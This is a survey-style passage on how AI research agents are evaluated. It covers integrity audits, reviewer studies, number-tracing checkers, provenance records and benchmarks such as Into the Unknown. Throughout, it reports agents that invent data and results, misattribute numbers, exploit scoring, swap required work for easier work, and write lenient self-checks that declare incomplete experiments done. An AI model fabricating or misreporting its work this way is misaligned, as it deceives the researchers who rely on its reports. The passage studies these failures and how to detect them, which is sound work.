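*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 201 open-ended tasks from machine-learning workshops, found synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks where a coding agent was supposed to run experiments. Synthetic data can be legitimate, for example to test a method on a problem with a known answer, but it is misleading when a paper presents it as a measurement of something real.

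Pressure to finish may explain some of this behaviour. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes SciIntegrity-Bench, which puts models in situations where the only correct answer is to admit that they can't complete the task. When the necessary data was missing, all seven tested models made some up, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. Removing the explicit pressure to finish sharply reduced undisclosed invention, but the models still invented data. A careful reader can object to data that a paper openly calls synthetic, but finding an undisclosed substitution usually requires the code or the data files.

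Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly found that Claude Code occasionally fabricated results when its experiments failed. An evaluation that keeps only successful projects would miss much of this, because it would leave out the cases where the agent is most likely to fabricate results.

### Human reviewers and the FARS papers

FARS, the system that had produced 100 papers in 228 hours, went on to write 166 in 417 hours. It kept the proposal, plan, code, logs and results of every project. Its developers recruited volunteers, mostly PhD students with peer review experience, to review the papers with access to all of this material (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *FARS*). The volunteers wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers. They rated each paper from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance, and looked for eight kinds of integrity problem.

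No human reviewer gave any paper more than 6, and the papers averaged 3.23. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which saw only the manuscripts, gave 165 of the FARS papers an average of 5.00. Human ratings varied more, so despite the lower average, a larger share of papers reached 6 with human reviewers (11.4%) than with the automated one (1.8%). But 14 of the 16 papers that averaged 6 from human reviewers had only one review. The other two were among the 95 papers with two or three reviews.

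Access to the logs probably explains only part of the low human ratings. Reviewers criticised the experiments in about 93% of reviews, most often for using too few datasets or for results that might not generalise. A reader can usually see such weaknesses in the manuscript. By contrast, reviewers recorded a formal integrity violation in 16.7% of reviews, covering 39 papers, or 27.9% of those reviewed.

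A language model then sorted the reviewers' comments by type of problem. The most common integrity concern, raised in 22.7% of reviews, was problems with experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or the omission of unfavourable runs. Reviewers also raised concerns about invented results in 7.4% of reviews, methods or baselines that did not exist as described in 7.8%, and invented citations in 5.7%.

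Tang and colleagues say that their audit reliably catches the most serious failures. Their evidence is that reviewers who mentioned an invented result usually also recorded a formal violation (16 of 21 cases). This shows that reviewers took such problems seriously once they noticed them, but not how many they missed, because nobody had planted known errors in the papers. In at least 31 of the 39 papers with a violation, only one reviewer recorded one, although some of these papers had only one reviewer. Two of the named reviewers also helped develop FARS.

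### ScientistTwo and its four audits

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better record for a system from Google. For each of 107 problems taken from papers at leading machine-learning conferences, the system had to beat the published human method and write a paper explaining how. It succeeded on 86, with an average improvement of 25.2% and a median of 7.7%. The median is a better guide to a typical project, because a few very large gains can raise the average. Nine human reviewers compared 33 of the papers with the human originals and rated the two groups about equal overall.

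Nam and colleagues report results for four integrity audits on 49 of the 86 papers. They used audits that Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, had developed for an earlier Google system:

- Score verification runs the code again and compares its scores with the paper's.
- The specification check looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the way the program is scored.
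- Reference verification searches academic databases for each entry in the bibliography.
- Method–code alignment uses a language model to judge whether the code does what the method section describes.

All 49 papers reproduced their scores and described methods that matched their code. None broke the task's rules, and all 1,814 references were real. But the system had already corrected the papers using agents designed to fix three of these four kinds of fault. Without those corrections, one of 50 projects exploited its scoring, 19 of 1,840 references failed the check, and 11 of 50 papers described a method that did not match the code. All 50 papers passed score verification even without the corrections.

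When the method section doesn't match the code, the repair rewrites the section to fit the code. This makes the paper more accurate but doesn't improve the experiment. The final audit results show that the repairs worked on the faults they targeted, but are much weaker evidence about faults that neither the repairs nor the audits cover.

### Why the results differ so much

The two sets of checks overlap less than their names suggest.

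| What the reviewer checks | ResearchArena | ScientistTwo's audits |
|---|---|---|
| Reported results | Compares them with result files and logs | Compares them with a fresh run of the code |
| Method | Looks for missing components and different settings | Objects only to a fundamentally different algorithm |
| References | Must exist and have correct details | Must match a real publication |
| Departures from the plan | Yes | No |
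| Size and fairness of the experiments | Yes | No |
| Code that exploits the scoring | Not as a separate check | Yes |

Rerunning the code, as *PaperBench* also does, is a stronger check than reading a results file, but it can still miss problems. Kimi Code's program with the built-in constants would produce similar numbers on every run, so catching it would require another check. A rerun also can't correct for luck in the selection, because ScientistTwo chooses its best idea by its results on the same benchmark.

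The missing checks concern some of the most common faults. Half of the ResearchArena papers had underpowered experiments, and poor experimental design was the leading integrity concern in the FARS reviews. The paper on the new training schedule could pass all four of ScientistTwo's audits, because none checks whether both groups of models trained for the same length of time.

The reference results also look further apart than they are because ResearchArena counts papers with at least one bad reference, while the ScientistTwo audit counts individual references. Before correction, 1% of ScientistTwo's references failed. Each paper had about 37 references, so if the failures were scattered at random, roughly a third of the papers would contain at least one, close to Claude Code's 36% in ResearchArena. The share of uncorrected ScientistTwo papers with a mismatched method, 22%, is also not far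 below the 31% of Claude Code papers with wrong results or settings, even though the ScientistTwo audit judges methods more leniently. Much of the apparent difference between the two systems therefore comes from the repairs and from what each team counted.

The repairs are a real improvement, and other evidence supports the view that a system's design affects the honesty of its papers. Meng and colleagues ran five research systems on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and audited 15 papers from each. The share of invented references ranged from none to 21%. It was highest in the two systems that relied on the model's memory for citations, while those that retrieved citations from databases had few or none. In AutoResearchClaw, the writing stage had no information about how the program worked, and only three of its 15 papers matched their code. Other failures arose when the writing stage took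 a number from the wrong run. The results favour Meng and colleagues' own system, ScientistOne, which came first or tied for first on all four checks, and they had to adapt the four competitors to unfamiliar tasks. Still, differences this large are hard to attribute to the model, since all five systems used the same one.

ScientistTwo also had easier conditions for honest reporting. It started from a published method with a defined benchmark, whereas the ResearchArena agents had only a topic. When none of its ideas beat the human result, it stopped without writing a paper, so every paper in its audit came from a project with a positive result. It used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and spent an average of $3,765 and about two and a half days on each problem. The results can't show how much each advantage contributed.

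Applying both sets of checks to the same papers would separate differences between the systems from differences in what the reviewers looked for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues have released all 117 ResearchArena papers with their code and logs, so another team could run the four audits on them.

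## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

When the workspace doesn't support a number in a paper, the agent may have fabricated it, meaning that no run produced it, or misattributed it, meaning that a run did produce it, but with a different random seed, metric or experiment. For example, if the paper on the new training schedule also reports a 21% error rate on a second test that the laboratory never ran, that number is fabricated. If the paper calls 18% the average of the twenty runs when it is the error rate of the best one, the number is misattributed, and a search of the results files for 18% will still find it.

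Better record-keeping could prevent most misattribution, but it would do less to stop an agent from inventing results. ResearchArena's counts of papers that differ from their workspace don't separate misattributed results from invented ones.

### Labelling unsupported numbers by hand

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried to separate them using the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents wrote follow-up papers to published research. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, had graded each submission four times, and the team re-analysed all 540 judgments by criterion. Most failures were on criteria that compare the paper with the work. Submissions failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether its numbers could be traced. In one typical failure, the paper reported 400 passes through the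 training data where the logs showed 320. The judge reported hard-coded results in only 1% of the relevant checks, although it may have missed some.

Two of the researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. They saw the text around each number and the three best matches from the agent's files, and could open other files. They set aside 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files only as values for something else, and 6 had no source there. Those 47 made up 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 81% after Alfaqeeh and colleagues corrected for the way they had sampled the numbers.

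| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline |
| An average error over three seeds | The error for one seed |
| An overhead of 1.57 times for a quantum circuit | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

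The six numbers without a source are not necessarily fabricated. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and not saved them.

### Why finding the number is not enough

The obvious automatic check is to search the project's files for each reported number. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this check. A misattributed number passes because, by definition, it is in the files. An invented number will often pass too, because a large project's files contain so many numbers that almost any plausible value is among them. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers so that the values were certainly wrong, 88% of the changed values still matched a number in the files.

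That 88% also weakens the conclusion that most unsupported numbers are misattributed. If the agents had invented all 53 and these matched as often as the altered values did, about 47 would have appeared in the files by chance, and 47 did. The comparison is rough because the unsupported numbers may differ from the altered ones in precision and in the size of the files around them. Some matches are hard to explain by chance, such as a fidelity of 0.9992 that belongs to the baseline, but the 1.57 seconds probably has nothing to do with the quantum circuit. The four-in-five figure is therefore the share of unsupported numbers that exist somewhere in the files, and the share that agents misattributed could be much lower.

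### The claim-to-evidence checker

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker to do better than a simple search. It uses fixed rules and no language model to test whether the words around a number in the paper match the words around it in the files.

1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper's source, and keeps those with at least two significant digits. It also records the context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
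2. It looks for values that round to the reported number in files that programs wrote, such as logs and tables of results. It excludes the paper, code and notes, because a number that the agent typed there isn't evidence of a run. It also ignores large blocks of raw data.
3. It scores how well the words attached to each matching value, such as its column header and file name, fit the context in the paper.
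4. It repeats the search for ten decoys, which are the same number with its last digit shifted up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every decoy. Otherwise it abstains.

If $C$ is the set of words around the number in the paper and $E$ the set attached to the value in the files, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

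Suppose the paper on training schedules describes its 18% with the words "new", "schedule", "held-out", "test", "error" and "rate", and the files label the matching value "new schedule, run 7, test error". Ignoring the run number, the two sets share four of seven distinct words, so the score is $4/(\sqrt{7}\times\sqrt{6})$, or 0.62, which is well above the threshold. But one of the decoys is 20%, and if another run of the new schedule had a 20% error rate, its label would also score 0.62. The checker would then abstain, even though the 18% is traceable. If the paper had reported 18.04%, the decoys would all lie between 17.94% and 18.14%, and a tie would be much less likely.

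The threshold is low enough that some misattributed numbers can pass. If the paper wrongly reported 18.04% as the average of the twenty runs, the extra word "average" would lower the score only to 0.53, and the checker would probably certify the number.

### How reliable the checker is

The checker certified 85 numbers as traceable, and human labellers confirmed 78 of them (92%). The researchers had fixed the checker's threshold before labelling anything. The result was similar on eight new submissions, where 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. Both labellers were authors of the study, but they worked without seeing the checker's verdicts and agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled.

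The checker certified only about 23% of reported results, but failing to certify a number does not show that it is false. An estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers in the fresh submissions were traceable, as were 72% in the earlier ones, so it would usually be wrong to assume that an uncertified number had no source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13, it had found the right source but the score fell just short, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and many unrelated words. For 6, a decoy matched equally well, and for the other 18, a wrong entry scored higher than the right one.

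They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same text and the same three best matches that the human labellers had seen. Across all 211 results, Claude accepted 95% of the traceable numbers as traceable, along with 19 of the 53 untraceable ones. The checker accepted 7 of the untraceable numbers. The table compares the methods on 129 results that the researchers had not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

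| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable | Not traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 127 | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 11 |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 1 |

On these results, the checker and Claude both have 89% precision. The checker makes fewer mistakes because it accepts fewer numbers. Its practical advantages are that it costs almost nothing to rerun, gives the same answer every time and shows which entry it relied on. The two work best together, since only one of the 52 numbers that both accepted was untraceable. A person could then concentrate on the numbers that they didn't both accept.

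Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 whole submissions containing 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's and 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, because they say the checker certifies about half of the traceable numbers whichever agent wrote them. But they deliberately filled about 40% of their samples with certified numbers, which makes these rates look similar across agents. In an ordinary mix, the checker certifies only about a third of traceable numbers, so it could not have certified 76% of Astra's unless they were unusually easy to check. Clear file labels and fewer numbers per paper may explain some of the gap.

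### A second judge

The pass rates on *Into the Unknown* also depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the official instructions and rubric. Claude passed 12 for integrity, whereas the official judge had passed 6. They disagreed on eight submissions. Claude passed seven that the official judge had failed and failed one that the official judge had passed.

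Both judges ranked the groups of agents in the same order. OpenAI's agents failed the fewest integrity criteria (3.5% under the official judge and 1.3% under Claude), followed by Anthropic's (16.7% and 8.1%) and the open-weight models (27.6% and 23.9%). The official judge is an OpenAI model, but Claude, an Anthropic model, also ranked OpenAI's agents first. Claude was more lenient than the official judge towards every group, and the gap was largest for Anthropic's agents, at 8.6 percentage points. With so few submissions, that extra leniency could be chance. The two judges also ran in different software, so the model may not explain all of it. Nobody settled the judges' disagreements by hand, and it is unknown which judge's pass rates are closer to the truth.

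### Recording the source as the work is done

A checker has to reconstruct links that the agent could have recorded when it ran the experiment. AutoResearchClaw, one of the systems in the earlier audit of ScientistOne and its competitors, records them. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a registry that stores every value the experiments produce and the condition that produced it. The writing agent can read the registry but cannot change it. After the agent writes a draft, a program compares each number with the registry entries for the same condition and rejects the paper if a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match.

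Liu, Qiu and colleagues tested the system with and without this check on ten topics, keeping the best of three attempts at each. An automated judge would accept three papers with the check and five without it, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had recorded. Comparing acceptance rates alone would therefore have favored the version with made-up numbers. But the registry doesn't cover the description of the method, and most of AutoResearchClaw's papers failed that part of the earlier audit.

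People also lose track of sources. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, examined 26 values that researchers in a materials laboratory had typed into their notebook. Only 13 matched what the software extracted from the attached files, 4 differed, and 9 had no counterpart. They then changed the notebook to store each value with its source file and software version, or with its formula if it was calculated. In two trial studies, AI agents recorded 46 values this way, and all stayed the same when the notebook extracted or calculated them again. The trials were small and the agents had instructions never to type a number themselves, but they show that recording a source for every value is practical.

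### Agent-native research artifacts

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the paper as the main record of a project with an agent-native research artifact. This is a folder with four linked parts: the claims and reasoning, the code and its settings, a tree of everything the researchers tried (including dead ends), and the raw results. Each claim points to an experiment, which points to its results. A background tool builds the folder during the project by reading the conversation between researcher and agent after each session. Another tool compiles such a folder from a finished paper and its code.

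Verification has three levels, each slower than the last:

- **Level 1** takes seconds. A program checks that the required fields exist and that every link leads somewhere.
- **Level 2** takes minutes. An agent reads the folder and judges, without running any code, whether the evidence supports the claims.
- **Level 3** takes hours to days. An agent that cannot see the reported results reruns small versions of the main experiments to see whether they point in the same direction.

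To test Level 2, Liu, Pei and colleagues planted five errors in each of 23 artifacts. The agent caught 95 of the 115 errors. It found every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment, but only 5 of 23 experiments that pointed to a nonexistent claim. A program could catch both kinds of error by following the links. None of the planted errors attributed a number to an existing experiment that didn't produce it. The agent's grades were less reliable than its findings, because in 17 of the 23 cases it rounded the average up just enough to recommend acceptance.

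For Level 3, agents tried to reproduce results from 15 machine-learning papers, with a budget of 14 to 20 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per paper. Agents given the new artifacts had a success rate of 64.4%, compared with 57.4% for agents given the original papers and code. Part of this advantage may come from expert rubrics, which were used to make the artifacts but weren't available to the other agents. One of the 15 runs with artifacts contained fabricated results, compared with two of the 15 without. The team compiled all the artifacts after the original research was done, so the experiment didn't test artifacts recorded during the work.

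Compiling can introduce errors. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a tool that turns a claim such as "A is 8.4 times faster than B" into a calculation on the recorded results. It could give a pass or fail result for 40 of the 243 claims in 33 artifacts, and 8 of those 40 failed. Two failures exposed errors in published papers, which their authors confirmed. One of these papers claimed a speed-up of 8.4, but its own table gave 8.7. Four other failures came from mistakes in the compiled artifact. In a separate test, the compiler had swapped the headings of two columns, so the record misattributed every number under them even though each number had a source.

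ARATest also caught all 553 errors that He and colleagues planted in tables, while two versions of a language-model judge caught 342 and 319. The errors came from only two artifacts, and each error broke a comparison that the tool had been set up to calculate. The result is a good reason to leave arithmetic to a program, but it provides little evidence about checking claims that can't be written as calculations.

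### Event traces

A project's artifacts describe its state, and a trace would preserve the events that led to it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log that agents can add to but not delete from. Besides listing an agent's calls to models and tools, as ordinary logs do, it would give every experiment log, draft and claim its own identifier.

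Their worked example is a paper that claims an improvement of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment shows a smaller one. The trace would contain records of the experiment's log, the draft, and the claim, with the claim linked to the exact row and value it relies on. A checker would then add its verdict, along with the claimed and actual values. A reviewer could look up the number directly instead of reading thousands of calls. Because rejected attempts stay in the log, the reviewer could also see the other nineteen runs of the new training schedule.

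Yin and colleagues describe a design but report no implementation or test. To limit overhead, they suggest storing only identifiers and digital fingerprints for most files and keeping detailed links for the most important claims. The system in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) already implements parts of this idea. It records the command, times, errors and output file fingerprints for every substantial run, then links each result to its code, settings and seed.

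### Traceable numbers from bad experiments

Tracing a number to its run doesn't show that the experiment worked or that the result is real. In one AutoResearchClaw project, the agent compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. All eight had a measured bias of exactly zero, so the experiment failed to distinguish them. The zeros were real measurements, so the paper passed the registry's check. Kimi Code's invented benchmark results could also pass such a check, because its program wrote them to the results files.

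Choices in the analysis can matter as much as the experiment. When Penkov and Shen measured the thickness of a coating, the result ranged from 230 to 770 nanometres depending on which two areas of the surface they compared. Their notebook saves the chosen areas, so anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same number, but that doesn't show the areas were well chosen.

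## Testing agents on questions that have no known answer

Most of the tests so far compare an agent's work with something that already exists, such as a reference program, a published result or the project's own logs. A new question has no published answer to check against, and although logs can confirm that the agent ran the experiment it describes, they can't confirm that the experiment answers the question. Mathematics is a partial exception because a proof checker can verify a new proof, but experimental research rarely has an equivalent.

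An evaluator can set a metric and measure how far the agent improves it. But as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, this leaves out much of what researchers do, including choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle them and recognising that an approach has failed. If the laboratory asks its agent for a training schedule that lowers the error rate, a held-out test measures success well enough. But if it asks why the old schedule stops helping late in training, the agent has to devise an experiment that separates the possible explanations, and there is no score for whether it chose a good one.

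Blind peer review can be used for any question, but the two NeurIPS experiments showed that it is noisy. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Evaluators have therefore tried other standards. A scientist can set conditions before the work starts, researchers who have privately studied the same question can grade the result, or the evaluator can hide a published paper from the agent and see how much of it the agent rediscovers.

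### Conditions that a scientist sets in advance

*Into the Unknown* consists of 15 studies that ten scientists proposed as follow-ups to their own papers. Nearly all of the scientists work or have worked at US Department of Energy national laboratories, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these studies, and each would merit publication if done well.

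Some of the problems have a clear target, such as finding a way to choose measurements that reconstructs a function faster than two existing methods. About half are more exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. For these, the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

For each problem, the agent receives the original paper, its code, its data and a task specification, and returns a new paper, the code behind it and the logs. The grader then applies the problem's two rubrics. The direction-specific rubric covers what the follow-up must deliver and establish. The integrity rubric covers faults that would make the work untrustworthy whatever it reported, such as results that can't be traced to the logs.

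The agent never sees the rubrics, but the task specification includes every condition in them, as well as which parts of the original study must stay the same and which the agent may change. An agent therefore can't fail by guessing wrongly what the scientist wanted. When criteria are open, the usual danger is that an agent will write to satisfy them without doing the work. That danger is smaller here because the grader also has the code and logs.

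Turning a scientist's standard into criteria takes some effort. For the problem about choosing measurements, an early version of the task required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version requires that, on at least four of the five, the new method match the final accuracy of both older methods with at most half the measurements. Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and rubrics from the scientists' short proposals, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Starting from a draft saves time, but the scientists may have left in requirements that they would not have thought of themselves.

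The criteria fall under three conditions:

1. Integrity: the work contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims.
2. Completeness: the submission includes everything the task requires, so that a grader can assess it.
3. Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

Let $p_k$ be the share of the criteria for condition $k$ that a submission passes. Under the strict rule, $G_k = 1$ if $p_k = 1$, and $G_k = 0$ otherwise. A submission is valid only if it passes every criterion for all three conditions:

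$$V = G_1 \times G_2 \times G_3.$$

A looser rule counts a condition as met when $p_k \geq 0.9$. A submission that passed 46 of the 50 criteria for sufficiency would meet that condition under the looser rule but not under the strict one.

### No valid submissions out of 135

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. They had internet access and no time limit, and for six of the problems they had eight Nvidia H200 processors. In early trials, agents often stopped before they had a complete submission, so the testers relaunched each agent in the same workspace until it judged its own work complete, up to a limit of five rounds. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each criterion four times, and a criterion counted as passed if at least three of the gradings passed it.

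None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions met each condition under the two rules.

| Agent | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, strict | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, strict | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
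| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 90% rule would not change the overall result much. The number of an agent's submissions that meet all three conditions can't be higher than the number that meet the condition it satisfies least often. So at most four submissions from Astra, three from Opus 5.5 and one from GPT-5.6-Sol could pass, or eight of 135 in total.

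Despite the strict result, some agents may have achieved what the scientist was looking for. The most common failure, in 128 submissions, was inadequate files or records, such as the lack of a plan timestamped before the evaluation runs. Many journals would publish a paper without such a plan. Only 83 submissions missed a scientific target that the scientist had set. The other 52 failed on something else, and at least 45 of them had inadequate files or records. But a submission that hits its target with the wrong protocol may not have shown what it claims.

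The share of individual criteria passed is more useful for comparing agents. On the direction-specific rubric, it ranged from 44.3% for GLM-5.3 to 83.6% for Astra. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 60.2% and the newer Opus 5.5 passed 80.0%, a clear improvement that doesn't show under the strict rule, where both scored zero.

The most frequent integrity faults were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradict the evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent never did (68). The re-analysis of these judgments found that most of the wrong numbers do appear somewhere in the agents' files.

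### Whether the judge agrees with the scientists

To test the grading, the scientists read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own papers. They said whether each had met its goal, what its main weaknesses were and how it compared with the original paper in quality and impact. The developers split the answers into separate criticisms and looked for each in the rubrics and the judge's verdicts.

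| What the criticism concerned | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Perfect agreement on the first row is reassuring, but the test starts from faults that the scientists found, so it can only show whether the judge missed any of them. It can't measure how often the judge rejects something that a scientist would accept. If a submission must meet every criterion, a few of these wrongful rejections could make a valid submission fail.

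The last row shows what the rubrics leave out. One scientist complained that a follow-up summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same passages as substantive because they compared the method with several others.

The judge was also fairly consistent. Astra gave 86.5% of the 52 submissions the same overall grade in all four gradings, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual criteria, so its inconsistencies must have fallen more often on the criteria that decided whether a submission passed.

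### What went wrong during the runs

The developers inspected 64 trajectories by hand for recurring weaknesses. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of trying again. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier.

Claude Fable 5 produced a good example of lenient checking. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, even though four planned experiments were missing, and the agent kept trusting that report in later reviews.

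GPT-5.6-Sol had a different problem on a task about modelling the forces between atoms in metals. Its method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data but lost when trained on all of it. It also missed its target for using less data and did worse than the baseline on all three additional metals. The agent acknowledged all this, checked that its records were complete and wrote the paper. The developers object that it stopped pursuing its assigned goal when it still had time. They don't object to publishing a negative result in itself, which a human scientist might also do. More hours alone would probably not have helped, since an agent's longer runs scored no better than its shorter ones.

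### Grading by researchers who have studied the same question

A rubric covers only what its writers thought of in advance. Kirgis and colleagues had people grade the whole paper instead, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's attempt as if for a conference. The authors have spent months on the question, so they know it better than almost any other reviewer would. The agent can't look up their answer because the paper isn't public.

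The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first is about whether changes to a language model's weights can control its persona by adjusting each character trait independently. The second is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The question was how to detect a harmful drop without knowing the right answers, while ignoring harmless changes in the data. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach.

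Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each paper it had $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits, and open web access. It could also send drafts to a reviewing subagent and to outside tools such as the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The team set a five-day deadline, then extended it by a day when both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rated a weak reject. The team's other interventions were repairing a fault in the scaffold and asking for a more readable rewrite.

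Reviewers gave the persona paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and were confident in both verdicts. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent did propose a detector that used only the model's predictions. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 on artificial shifts in the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

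The agents did much better at the engineering. They debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had expected them to hit errors they couldn't resolve. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. In the persona project, the agent found that training a model only on the style of misbehaviour did not make it misbehave more broadly, a result the team considered potentially interesting.

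Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out why such a promising start led nowhere, and describe five failures:

- Poor judgment about what would be publishable. Both agents rejected good hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data.
- Little creativity in response to criticism. The automated reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
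- Failure to start again. The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches in its first 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time on its negative result.
- Poor awareness of resources. Neither agent spent half of its credits, and the persona agent, which had planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five.
- Drift from instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

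The team members don't all agree on these labels. Some of them saw the problem labeled "lack of creativity" as faulty reasoning, or as the agent's inability to abandon an early commitment.

### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, including two pilots and a repeat with another model. But the runs cover the same two questions, so they are decent evidence of how these agents tend to behave and much weaker evidence of how agents would do on other kinds of research, such as modest extensions of existing work.

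The graders may also have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own solutions. They had co-authored the evaluation, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team discloses this and argues that the papers were too poor for bias to have changed the verdict. The automated reviews partly support that argument, because these reviewers had no solution of their own to defend and never recommended acceptance in the agent's own rounds of self-review. However, they usually gave a weak reject, and the test included no good paper, so they might simply reject everything. The Stanford reviewer did recommend acceptance of some early drafts, and both agents gave that too much weight. Outsiders can't yet check the verdicts on both papers, because the team withheld the detailed logs and the agent's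 paper for the study that was still private.

A weak scaffold might also explain the results. The fault in OpenClaw forced the persona agent to restart its session five times and the TabPFN agent 14 times, and each restart erased some of the agent's memory. To test this explanation, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. The new agent did clearly better at finding a dataset with real shifts, but otherwise it failed in much the same way, with experiments too small to support a conclusion and no original contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and keeping only a few hundred dollars of it for the writing.

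The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the poor results. A scaffold designed for research might still do better, and two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought scaffold limitations might explain a failed run. The study's design may also have encouraged weak papers, because the agents had to submit something and could not report that they had failed to find an answer.

Both models are now a generation old. On *Into the Unknown*, their successors passed noticeably more of the scientists' criteria, so current models might also get better scores from the authors. This is a guess, because meeting stated requirements is a different skill from seeing that a project needs a new idea. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run the test on more papers and with stronger models.

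Kirgis and colleagues' findings on honesty seem to conflict with those of *Into the Unknown*. They saw no sign that the agents misrepresented experiments to make their papers more appealing, and the agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence didn't support. In *Into the Unknown*, however, Opus 4.8 failed the integrity rubric on all 15 of its follow-ups, and GPT-5.6-Sol failed it on nine. The main reason is probably that Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception, whereas one careless mismatch between paper and code is enough to fail the rubric. They had also told the main agent to double-check its subagents, and it caught five cases of invented or misreported results before they reached the final draft.

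### Recovering a hidden paper

Unpublished questions are scarce, and so are scientists with time to grade the answers. *ResearchClawBench* avoids both problems by using published papers and withholding them from the agent. A score of 50 means the agent's evidence is as strong as the hidden paper's.

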